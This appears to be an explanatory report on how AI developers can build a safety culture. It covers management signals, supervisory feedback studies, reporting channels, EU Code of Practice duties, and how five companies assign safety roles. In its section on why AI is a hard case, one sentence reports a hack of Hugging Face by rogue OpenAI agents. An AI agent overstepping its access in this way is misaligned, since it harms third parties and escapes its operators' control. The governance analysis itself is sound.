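# Building a safety-first culture in an AI developer: management, roles, rewards and measurement

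## What a safety culture is and why AI developers are asked to have one

An organisation's safety culture is the shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how it treats safety when safety conflicts with other goals, such as speed, revenue or prestige. The term began in nuclear power and later spread to aviation, rail and medicine. More recently, researchers and regulators have started asking the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to build safety cultures too.

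Most of these companies already publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards each one requires. But when a launch date is close, a test result is ambiguous and a competitor has just released something better, the framework settles only part of what happens next. The rest depends on what the people making the decision think their employer really wants.

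### Where the term came from

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from older disasters (AUC is a common score for model performance), describes an industry that was always in a hurry. The Politburo wanted nuclear plants built faster, and the industry ignored design flaws to comply. The test started many hours late because nearby factories needed the power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift did not recognise that the reactor had reached a dangerous state, and the operators afterwards insisted that they had followed the procedures.

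The phrase "safety culture" first appeared that same year, in a report on the accident by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It spread before people agreed on its meaning. The group then defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known by its series number, INSAG-4. In shortened form, the definition says that a safety culture is whatever in an organisation and its people makes sure that safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

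The group divided this into a framework, which managers must build, and the attitude of staff at every level who work within it. It considered good practices essential but not enough if people carried them out mechanically. It expected readers to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves. It reasoned that attitudes, though intangible, have tangible effects.

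Other definitions are also in use. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, guidance from the British rail industry's safety body, lists several, including "the way we do things around here". People can use a phrase this vague to explain any accident after the fact, which is a good reason to distrust it when they give no specifics.

The term "safety culture" has been more useful when investigators have tied it to specific failings that a company can check for. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver had been looking at a phone, and *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts that the US National Transportation Safety Board identified the driver's role as the probable cause. But the board also named weak risk assessment, poor oversight of the test drivers and a lack of measures against the complacency that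 automation causes, and it attributed all of these to Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

### Culture, climate and management system

SKYbrary's *Safety Culture*, an entry in an online reference work on aviation safety, treats a safety culture as an organisation's commitment to safety and a safety management system as its competence in safety. People often confuse the two. The management system is the rules, roles, procedures and records through which an organisation manages safety. In an AI company, it would include the frontier safety framework, the tests for dangerous capabilities, the sign-offs before release and the incident log. An organisation needs both the system and the culture. Air traffic staff who believe that moving traffic is the real priority will find ways around the rules, and they get that belief from their colleagues and, above all, their bosses.

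Safety climate is how staff currently perceive the company's real priorities. It is the part of safety culture that a survey can measure, and it can shift quickly. If managers overrule a well-known safety objection to make a launch date, staff will revise their view of the company's priorities within days, whatever the company still promises in its framework. Staff mostly learn from the priorities management shows through its decisions, called enacted priorities, rather than from those it states, called espoused priorities.

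Culture runs deeper than climate and includes things that staff would not think to mention in a survey. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein divided culture into three levels to help uncover them, and nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* applies his scheme to nuclear plants. The scheme also fits AI companies fairly well.

The top level consists of artifacts, the practices and objects a visitor could see, such as a published framework or a pre-release test report. Some artifacts are less deliberate. For example, Kroll and colleagues recall that Meta's chief operating officer named a personal conference room "Only Good News".

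Espoused values are an organization's stated aims. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the published policies of twelve companies, quotes Amazon's aim to "not expose critical capabilities that have the potential to create severe risks".

Underlying assumptions are at the bottom, and people take them so much for granted that nobody argues for them. Kroll and colleagues find that people in AI development assume a good score on a safety benchmark, a standard test of a model's behaviour, amounts to safety. This assumption isn't written in any framework, but it still determines whether people treat a good score as the end of the discussion or the start of one.

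Schein advised looking for places where the artifacts contradict the espoused values and then asking what drives the behaviour. A company might announce that safety comes first while its quarterly goals reward releases and its safety reviewers cannot veto them. Kroll and colleagues list both problems among the ways bad incentives show up in AI. The underlying assumption is presumably that shipping matters more than fixing problems, and a new mission statement will not change it.

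*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or lower on risk culture, a near-synonym for safety culture that comes from risk management. The grades are based on what companies put in their policies. Anthropic got 50% with a commitment to regular compulsory training in information security, and xAI got 50% with a statement that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. A company with excellent habits and a short policy would score badly. The low scores are therefore good evidence that, as of late 2025, most developers had promised very little about culture, but weak evidence about how their staff behaved.

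### Why written rules are not enough

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains why better rules alone are not enough to manage risk. Senior managers make the big decisions about risk, but people several levels below them create the risk and are the first to see it. Each layer of management in between has a reason to pass good news upward and hold back the rest. As a result, leaders can receive a small fraction of the relevant information and systematically underestimate the danger, even when nobody has broken a rule.

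Rules also need someone to apply them. An engineer might test a new model for dangerous biological knowledge, find that it scores just under the threshold, and suspect that the test was badly set up. The framework allows the launch to proceed at that score, but someone still has to decide whether the suspicion counts as a concern, whether to run the test again, and whether to hold the launch in the meantime. If the company added a rule that staff must repeat a test when in doubt, someone would still have to decide what counts as doubt.

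The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 is an example from outside AI of a company whose own test gave a correct warning but didn't lead it to change course. According to Kroll and colleagues, the bank's risk department ran an internal stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would badly hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The department responded by changing the model's assumptions. Interest rates then rose, and about two and a half years after the test the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

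*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, concludes that auditors should check both whether a company has safety policies and whether it looks for hidden faults before they cause an incident. The proposal borrows a scale from safety engineering that runs from "pathological" cultures, in which organisations deny problems and blame individuals, through reactive, bureaucratic and proactive ones to "generative" cultures at the top. A company that had extensive safety policies but made little effort to find hidden faults would rank around the middle.

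Kroll and colleagues warn companies against treating culture as a missing ingredient that they can add. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they complain that engineers treat culture like an operating system, when it only makes certain actions possible and respectable and does not carry them out. A good culture allows a junior pilot to overrule a senior one in an emergency, but whether that decision stands depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. For Kroll and colleagues, the deciding factor is whether the organisation has "agreed beforehand to treat this concern as decisive", so that staff don't have to win the argument again each time.

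The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows what can happen without a safety culture. Before the launch in January 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that the weather was colder than the rocket boosters were designed for. Managers at NASA and its contractor heard the warnings but went ahead with the launch, and the shuttle broke apart with seven people aboard.

People study cases like these because they ended badly, which weakens them as evidence. *Unsafe at any AUC* does not count the organisations that rushed, ignored their engineers and avoided an accident, so it can't show how much a good culture lowers the chance of one. The cases still support the narrower point that permission to object is different from power to stop the work, and an AI company can easily have the first without the second.

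### Why AI is a hard case

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2023 that AI developers would find it harder to build a safety culture than airlines or power stations did. One reason is that their staff have few safety routines to practise. Older industries teach safety through checklists and drills, which work because they deal with hazards that staff meet on the job. Most of the serious risks from AI are rare, lie in the future, or fall on people outside the company, and few of them can be handled with a checklist.

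AI companies also inherited their norms from academic computer science, which values openness, and from start-ups, which value speed. Few academics are used to thinking of their own research as dangerous. Cultures are hard to change once established, and Manheim saw little sign that AI companies were hiring people who cared about safety culture. That matters because a chief executive who sincerely wants to put safety first can't do so if most of the staff don't share that aim. Manheim also thought the companies put profit ahead of safety, whereas everyone at an airline or a hospital understands that work stops when there is a safety problem.

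Some parts of this argument have held up better than others. Serious accidents are also rare in aviation, so rare that nearly every organisation assumes it is already safe, according to SKYbrary. Aviation still has a strong safety culture. Some AI risks have also already led to incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, cited the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by rogue OpenAI agents and warned that such incidents would probably recur. The argument about who gets hurt is stronger, because a pilot shares the passengers' danger, while the engineer who approves a model for release usually bears no more of the risk than anyone else.

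Manheim's remaining worry was that a safety culture needs some agreement about what the dangers are, and the AI field has none. The literature tends to support him. Campos and colleagues start from expert warnings about risks ranging from cyberattacks to human extinction. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of catastrophe from hypothetical future systems as a distraction from the harms of AI in use. Both groups want clear accountability and staff who speak up, so a company can start building a safety culture without settling the disagreement. But the disagreement would matter a great deal when the company had to decide which concerns should stop a launch.

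*Unsafe at any AUC* also rejects the idea that AI is too novel for the old lessons, since haste, suppressed bad news and badly chosen incentives look much the same everywhere. This is compatible with Manheim's position, because the ways of failing are familiar even though some of the usual remedies don't transfer. He suggested building new routines from systematic risk analysis, audits and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He did not expect these to work by themselves, since carmakers whose managers did not care about emissions, for example, cheated on the emissions tests.

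### What the European Union asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and it was published in July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, a group its drafters assumed to include about 5 to 15 companies. In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define who is responsible for managing serious risks, give those people adequate resources, and promote "a healthy risk culture" (European Commission, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

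OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. A company that declines to sign must still show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce those duties by demanding documents, obtaining access to models, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

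The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for the providers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, Uuk writes, the Commission had followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many safety incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their practices in response. In between, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's technology department, set out how to interpret Commitment 8. The report concentrates on how responsibilities are allocated, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification, and covers risk culture in less depth.

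Campaign groups and researchers want the Commission to go further. In an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government, they urge EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, with the Commission's requests for information followed by evaluations, fines and, if need be, removal from the market (summarised by Uuk). They also object that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Claims about culture will be harder to verify than most. An inspector with access to a model can rerun a capability test, but checking a claim that staff feel free to raise concerns requires finding out what the staff think.

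## What managers have to do

Almost every company with hazardous work has a policy that puts safety first, so staff learn little about their employer from it. They work out the real priorities by watching their managers, and then act on them. A company that wants a safety culture has to start with what its managers decide and ask about on an ordinary day.

### How staff infer the real priority

Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, describe how workers infer priorities from their boss's behaviour. Workers know that parts of their job compete, such as speed and care, and they want to know which the boss will reward. On most days they can't tell, because the safe way of working is also fast enough, so they pay most attention to the occasions when safety and production conflict. If the boss favours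 production across a range of these occasions, workers conclude that production comes first and adjust their work to match. In an AI company, a team lead who asks every morning when the safety tests will finish, but never asks about the results, also teaches the team that production comes first.

Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, point out that safe work takes time and effort now, while its benefit is that some unlikely accident doesn't happen. Cutting a corner saves that effort and usually does no harm, so people learn to do it again. Zohar and Luria think a manager's attention and recognition can counter this, because they arrive quickly and people value them. An engineer deciding whether to rerun a doubtful safety test has the same incentive to cut corners, without even the risk of personal injury as a deterrent.

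A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why one visible exception can outweigh many speeches. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that the company puts safety first or the schedule first. Nearly any chief executive will give a speech about safety, so assume that all of them do in safety-first companies and 95% do in schedule-first ones. Ten such speeches raise the engineer's confidence that safety comes first from 50% to only about 63%. Then the chief executive overrules a documented safety concern to keep a launch date. If that happens in 5% of safety-first companies and 50% of schedule-first ones, the engineer's confidence drops to about 14%. The same arithmetic raises the engineer's confidence when the company gives up something it obviously wanted, such as a launch date, for safety.

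Staff usually watch their own manager most closely. *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices* (Zohar and Luria, 2004) found that supervisors' habitual way of handling safety predicted how their groups perceived the company's priorities. *Multilevel model of safety climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) found that the climate of the whole company affected workers' behaviour entirely through the climate of their own work group, and that groups within one company could differ meaningfully. Both findings are correlational, but they suggest that a research lead's team can treat safety tests as tasks to get through even when the chief executive is sincere about safety.

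### Giving supervisors feedback

If everyday talk influences what staff do, changing that talk should change their behaviour. *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) tested this in a metal-processing plant. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers about their latest exchange with their supervisor, and each supervisor received a weekly figure for how often those exchanges concerned safety. The supervisors' managers also saw the figures and used them to make clear that safety had priority.

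Zohar and Luria (2003) report that the share of exchanges about safety rose from 9% to an average of 58% in the 18 groups with feedback. Minor injuries fell in those groups, and nothing changed in 18 comparison groups. *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026), written for US aviation regulators, adds that the feedback ran for eight weeks and that earplug use rose from 25% to 73% and was still at that level five months later. It also says that injuries rose in the comparison groups, which contradicts Zohar and Luria's account. In both accounts, the groups with feedback did better.

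Zohar and Luria then tried a similar method at an oil refinery, a pasta and baked goods plant and a dairy plant, with 49 supervisors and 556 workers in total. Supervisors got feedback for three months, and observers kept recording workers' behaviour for another four. In the refining section of the refinery, the share of exchanges that were about safety rose from about 35% to 70%. The unsafe acts recorded there, such as skipping electrical grounding, fell from about 20% to almost none.

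The dairy plant improved less. Its supervisors went from 15% to nearly 50%, and unsafe acts levelled off at around 30%. The hardest habit to change was jamming doors open, because workers with carts and forklifts otherwise had to stop twice at every door. Management had also put less pressure on the supervisors there. None of the three plants had a comparison group, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. The pasta plant, for example, had recently gained a majority shareholder known for its emphasis on safety. Still, an AI developer can expect talk to do least for the safety step that takes the most time, which is probably rerunning a test in the last week before a launch.

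Zohar and Polachek ran a stronger test, a randomised trial in a factory that built sections of large metal structures. They assigned 13 supervisors to receive feedback and 13 to receive none. Students phoned seven to nine workers from each team at random times and asked how much importance their supervisor had seemed to place on safety, speed and teamwork in their last conversation. In two private sessions six weeks apart, each supervisor in the feedback group saw a bar chart of the team's answers and picked a target for the next round. The graduate students who ran the sessions had about an hour's training and gave no advice on which target to choose.

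The results, from questionnaires and inspections before and after the trial, were as follows:

| Measure | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 |
| Outside safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 |
| Self-reported safe behaviour (1 to 5) | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 |
| Perceived workload (1 to 5) | 2.75 to 2.37 | 2.73 to 2.64 |

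The audit scores are the most convincing, because the two auditors came from outside and did not know which teams had received feedback. Self-reported behaviour improved in both groups, perhaps because the phone calls reminded everyone about safety. The workers' ratings of what supervisors talked about are less convincing. They changed in the intended direction, but Zohar and Polachek report a starting average for teamwork of 0.77, which is below the scale's minimum of 1.

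The trial also gives an example of good safety talk. Zohar and Polachek contrast a conversation about output that ends with a general reminder to work safely with one that raises the safety rule most relevant to the job. In an AI company, a research lead might say "be careful with this one" about a new model, but asking which dangerous-capability test is most likely to be wrong if the team finishes by Friday would be more useful.

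In the factories, though, supervisors and auditors could see hazards such as a missing glove or an oily floor. A badly designed test is harder for a research lead to spot, so conversations about safety could double without the tests improving. Managers who know these conversations are being counted can also raise the count by adding a sentence about safety to every meeting. An AI developer that copied the method would need an independent check on the work itself, as the auditors provided in the factories.

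Sending managers on a course would be easier than giving them the feedback, but it may change less. Beckel and colleagues describe a two-and-a-half-hour course in safety leadership at twenty construction companies. Supervisors understood more afterwards and intended to use what they had learned, but the researchers found no measurable change among their workers. Nobody has compared the course with the feedback directly. The feedback at least tells managers what their own staff heard, which they may not have guessed.

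### When visits from executives help

Senior managers often try to show commitment by visiting the people who do the work. Beckel and colleagues cite a 2013 review that put leadership visits among the best-supported ways to improve safety culture in hospitals, but two randomised studies are less encouraging.

In *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005) divided a large teaching hospital into 23 units and randomly chose 11 for executive visits. An executive visited each of the 11 three times, about four weeks apart, for 30 to 60 minutes. Executives began by promising confidentiality and saying that they would hold nobody to account for revealing an error. They then asked about near misses, what was likely to harm the next patient and what management could do. Afterwards, nurses in the visited units scored the safety climate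 about the same (78.33 out of 100) as nurses in the other units (77.93).

Thomas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that visits improve the attitudes of the nurses who take part. They compared 85 nurses who had attended a visit with 198 nurses in the other units who had not, and found scores of 81.01 and 74.88. But attendance wasn't random. Executives came only in the daytime, so shifts explained most of the difference in who attended, and nurses who already thought well of management may have been more willing to attend. Even in this comparison, which favours the visits, attendees were not clearly more likely to agree that management would not knowingly compromise safety for productivity, the survey question closest to enacted priority. They were much more likely to agree that the hospital was doing more for safety than a year before, but three visits from an executive might be enough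 to prompt that answer.

The larger study, Tucker and Singer's *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (2013), found that visits could do harm. The researchers randomly selected US hospitals for an 18-month programme in which senior managers observed the work, met staff to discuss safety, then met again to decide which problems to fix. Before and after the programme, the researchers asked nurses whether quality and safety were improving. They compared 56 work areas that had visits with 138 in hospitals that did not. After adjusting for differences between the hospitals, they found that ratings in the visited areas had worsened by 0.17 points on a five-point scale relative to the others.

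Managers did visit about 91% of the areas at least once, and the average area identified 19 problems and acted on 11. Tucker and Singer suspect that the damage came from asking staff for their concerns and then not dealing with enough of them. In one emergency department, the manager spent an entire safety meeting getting staff to score their problems by importance, which left no time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of the problems, and its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. At another hospital, staff on one ward told managers that the medication room was too small for two nurses to work in at once. Managers watched the nurses try, agreed a plan with them and moved the room, and the ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7.

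Across the programme, nurses' ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy, and where a senior manager was responsible for more of the problems. Solving the problems scored as most severe and frequent made no detectable difference. Tucker and Singer didn't assign these approaches at random, so better-run areas may have done both more often, and only 24 work areas had scored their problems. But the approaches could plausibly have improved the ratings, because a manager who asks about safety raises an expectation, and staff then have an unusually clear chance to see whether the manager will commit any resources to meeting it.

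An AI developer should be careful about concluding that it should fix the easy problems first. Tucker and Singer measured nurses' perceptions of improvement because the hospitals would not share their incident records. When they later tried public data on patient outcomes, they found no significant relationship. Staff might be pleased that a slow testing tool has been repaired while the company still has no reliable test for whether its model can help make a biological weapon. Managers can earn trust through quick repairs, and they need to use some of that trust to get the hard problems reported and worked on.

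Programmes like these can also look better than they are when the hospitals that give up on them don't report results. Tucker and Singer note that of seven hospitals that tried an earlier version, only two kept it going for three years. Those two reported a better safety climate, but the five that gave up never published their results.

### Turning commitment into something people can check

Fixing problems takes people, money and time, so the allocation of these is a better test of a manager's commitment than a visit. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, makes this a duty of senior management. Under Measure 8.2, companies that sign the Code must ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with responsibility for managing serious risks. The Measure names four kinds:

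- **Human resources.** A safety team needs enough people with the right skills, and needs to keep them when a product launch is short of staff.
- **Financial resources.** These pay for things such as outside testers and specialist advice.
- **Access to information and knowledge.** Evaluators who first hear about a model's new abilities a week before launch can't test them properly, however large their budget.
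- **Computational resources.** Safety tests and safety research use the same scarce chips as training the next model, so this is where safety competes most directly with the company's main business.

The Measure only names the four kinds of resource, so the explanations are illustrations. It sets no minimum amounts and calls only for resources appropriate to the risks. A company could argue that almost any allocation was appropriate, so it is more useful to compare what managers promised with what the safety teams got. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to one safety problem was at least specific enough for people to check. For each of the four kinds of resource, a board can ask every quarter how much management allocated and how much the safety teams used.

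Two other records help to show what management puts first. One is how much time executives spend on safety in their meetings, although a long presentation that leads to no decision shouldn't count for much. The other is how many staff concerns received an answer, how long it took, and what changed. Given the hospital studies, a company should worry more about a long list of unanswered concerns than about a short list.

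Moved deadlines reveal the most about a manager's priorities, because staff can see what the manager gave up for safety. But a company might have no safety delays in a year either because it ignores warnings or because it plans well. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers do most of their risk work before the final training run, including setting the thresholds and predicting which safeguards the model will need. This leaves only measurement and an open-ended search for surprises near the end. A developer that followed this advice should need fewer delays. Counting delays is therefore less useful than checking whether managers really considered one each time someone raised a serious doubt about a launch.

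Some of this evidence should already exist at the companies that signed the Code. The European Commission's text requires them to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments so they can show these to the AI Office on request. If a developer has no record of why it kept to a launch date after a worrying result, that is also evidence.

### How bad news gets lost on the way up

Managers can only act on what they hear about, and even mild filtering of bad news adds up quickly over several layers of management. If each of four managers in a chain passes on 70% of the worrying news, less than a quarter of it reaches the top. This can happen without anyone lying, if each manager decides that three concerns in ten are too uncertain or too minor to pass on.

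News also changes as it moves up the organisation. An evaluator might write that a test could not rule out a dangerous ability because the model seemed to misunderstand the instructions. The team lead summarises this as "no evidence of the ability, some issues with the test". The research head, who has to fit twelve results on one slide, marks it green. Each summary is defensible, but the chief executive now believes the model passed a test that the evaluator found inconclusive. Staff who expect a bad reaction, based on how their manager has behaved before, will soften the first report too.

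Several measures can counter this, though the evidence for them is mostly indirect. The simplest is to attach the original report to the summary, so that the person who decides on a launch reads the evaluator's own words about any result in doubt. Managers can also bypass the reporting chain. The phone calls in Zohar and Polachek's trial did this on a small scale, because callers picked workers at random and no supervisor chose who would speak. A chief executive could similarly talk each month to a few engineers who were not chosen for having good news to report.

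Another option is a channel that doesn't depend on managers. Campos and colleagues want an audit function that can challenge decisions and is isolated from peer pressure, and they want the board to oversee senior management's decisions on risk. Measure 8.3 of the EU Code lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including room to challenge decisions about risk, anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that staff use, and appropriate action on the reports. The signs about use matter more than those about availability, because a company could have excellent channels and still receive no bad news through them.

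More channels will also bring in more problems, and Tucker and Singer doubt that this is always good. They suggest that many organisations would gain more from fixing known problems than from collecting new reports. At two of the hospitals where ratings fell most, a committee or other outside group had to validate a problem before anyone could start work on it. Their advice is reasonable for problems like a broken hospital bed, but weaker for an AI developer, where a single unreported doubt could concern a catastrophe. The company needs to hear that doubt even if it has no solution yet. When it has none, a manager should still reply, explain what the company will do in the meantime and give a date for the next answer.

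### An illustration: one quarter at an AI developer

The company, dates and numbers below are invented. It plans to release a new model in week 10.

| Week | Chief executive | Research head | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agrees staff, money and computing power for safety work with the board, and which test results would delay the launch | Gives the evaluators the training plan and early access to the model | Allocation and launch conditions, dated before the results exist |
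| 3 | Calls six engineers chosen at random and asks what worries them about the model | Sees a private chart of how important safety and speed sounded to staff in recent conversations, and sets a target | List of concerns from the calls; the chart stays private |
| 5 | Spends an hour with the evaluators and takes on two problems that involve other departments | Gets seven of their eleven problems fixed within 30 days and puts a name and date on the other two | Problem list with owners, dates and outcomes |
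| 7 | Reads an engineer's original note about a faulty biology test and moves the launch to week 12 | Reruns the test on computing power set aside in week 1 | The note, the decision and the reasons |
| 9 | Puts overdue safety work first on the executive meeting's agenda | Explains two missed dates and asks for another evaluator | Decisions from the meeting |
| 12 | Tells all staff why the launch moved and what the rerun found | Compares the resources promised in week 1 with those the team used | Figures for the board |

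Most of this work takes a few hours a week, but the decision in week 7 is harder. The model had scored just under the threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company's rules allowed the launch, and the sales team had already told customers the date. The engineer wrote that the model had misread some questions and that its true score could be higher. The research head could have summarised this as a minor problem with the test, but forwarded the engineer's note unchanged.

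In week 11 the rerun produces almost the same score. A competitor has released its own model by then, and people in the company are complaining that one engineer delayed the release by two weeks. At the staff meeting, the chief executive says that the delay was the right decision given what anyone knew in week 7, and thanks the engineer, who has agreed to be named. The chief executive asks the research head to have the biology test rebuilt before the next model is ready, and gives the evaluators the extra person they need to do it.

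## Who is responsible for safety

In the example above, the engineer's warning reached the chief executive only because the research head chose to forward it unchanged. A company can depend less on individual conscience if it decides in advance who must pass on a warning, who must act on it, and who checks that both happened.

Measure 8.1 of the EU's Code of Practice divides responsibility for serious risks into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's text also describes one allocation that regulators will presume to be good enough. A company that signs the Code can choose another, but then has to show that it works. Measure 1.1 requires the company to describe its allocation in its safety framework, and to confirm that framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market.

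### The four responsibilities

The Code names who could suitably hold each responsibility but says little about their powers. The powers described here are those that boards, risk managers and auditors usually have in other industries.

Oversight belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk committee, or to another independent body. In a small company, one board member can do it. Without this oversight, the chief executive in effect judges their own decisions. The committee agrees on how much risk the company may take, questions the executives and can send decisions back to them, but it doesn't run launches. It reports to the full board, which can replace the chief executive.

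Executives, such as the head of research or the head of product, own the risks their work creates and delegate narrower duties to the managers below them. A risk owner chooses and funds safeguards, delays a launch if necessary, and accepts the remaining risk if it is within the board's limits. Risk owners also manage the response to serious incidents and report to the chief executive.

The product manager should be responsible for the risk of a launch, despite being the person who most wants it to go ahead. Product managers control the engineers, the budget and the schedule, so nobody else can do much about the risk. If a safety department were responsible instead, product managers could treat safety as somebody else's job and concentrate on getting launches past the department.

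At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, is responsible for support and monitoring. This executive's staff, the company's challenge function, give risk owners methods and expertise, check that the owners follow the process, and dispute conclusions that seem weak. The executive can usually demand data, ask for another test and take a disagreement to the chief executive or the board committee. Some companies also give the executive a veto. Without this role, risk owners assess their own work, and nobody compares risks across teams. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for most of 2022, the year before it collapsed.

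The head of internal audit, or someone equivalent, is responsible for assurance, with help from outside auditors where appropriate. Auditors check whether the company's process for deciding if a model is safe enough works as the company describes. For example, they might pick five past launches and find out whether the evaluators' original results reached the person who approved each one. Auditors choose what to inspect, and they report their findings to the board. They don't judge whether a model is safe enough or approve launches. Without auditors, the board may know about the safety process only from the people who run it.

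### The three lines model

The four responsibilities closely follow the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes and many banks use. The managers who own the risk are the first line, the staff who support and challenge them are the second, and internal audit is the third. The board oversees all three.

Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) explains how AI companies could apply the three lines of defense model. He expected that, among other benefits, assigning the roles would help a company notice risks that nobody was covering. His *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) focuses on the third line, internal audit. Dangerous abilities can appear in an AI model without anyone predicting or noticing them, and the methods for assessing them are immature. Schuett argues that the board therefore needs a source of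 information that doesn't depend on senior management. Internal auditors could identify risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

He accepts that this might not be enough, and calls it an obvious first step. Large banks had all three lines before the 2008 financial crisis, and many still took ruinous risks. Auditors are also better at checking whether staff followed a procedure than whether the procedure was good. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every biology test in its framework, on time and with the right signatures, while the tests measured the wrong thing. An AI developer would need auditors who understand evaluations well enough to notice this, and few people do. Still, auditors don't need rare expertise to check that a signature is real and that a report reached its reader, and those are the points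 where bad news gets lost, as described earlier.

### Why the monitoring executive should not run research

Under the arrangement that the Code presumes to be adequate, the executive in charge of monitoring must not also be responsible for the core business that creates the risk, such as research or product development.

One reason to have a separate monitor is that fewer problems get missed. Suppose the head of research misses one serious problem in five, and a separate monitor misses one in five of those. Only 4% then get past both. If the head of research does both jobs, the second check will mostly repeat the mistakes of the first, and the figure stays close to 20%. In practice, monitors read the same test reports as the people they check and often trained in the same field, so the benefit is smaller than in this example. This is a reason to let monitors run some tests of their own.

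Incentives are the other reason. A head of research who promised a model by June has to decide in May whether an ambiguous result is serious. Even an honest person will find the reassuring explanation easier to believe. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's investment office lost about $6 billion on complex trades. A US Senate subcommittee reported in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that a few months earlier the office had adopted a new risk model, built by one of its own analysts, that cut its measured risk by about half.

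A monitor outside research, however, hears about problems later and understands them less well. Colleagues who would listen to a senior scientist may also ignore a risk officer who has never trained a model. This is a serious objection to separation in a company run by researchers. The usual remedy is to hire a monitor with technical standing and guarantee them access to the raw results, but a small company may not find anyone suitable.

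A safety director who reports to the head of research is not a separate monitoring executive, however independent-minded, because the head of research can overrule the director before anyone else hears of the disagreement. Safety and research have to report separately to the chief executive or the board.

### How five companies divide the work

Few developers began with arrangements this elaborate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, describes three policies in which developers said only that they intended to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by boards or third parties. Some companies have since published more detail, and their arrangements differ considerably.

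The roles below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

| Company | Who decides | Who advises or monitors | Who checks them |
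|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust see the decision first; outside review of compliance about once a year |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a person the chief executive names | Safety Advisory Group | Board's Safety and Security Committee reviews; board can reverse |
| Google DeepMind | One or more of three councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | AGI Safety Council | The same council reviews how the company applies the framework |
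| G42 | Frontier AI Governance Board | The same board, made up of risk, legal and responsible-AI staff | Audits |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Office of Responsible AI | Internal audit and the company's board |

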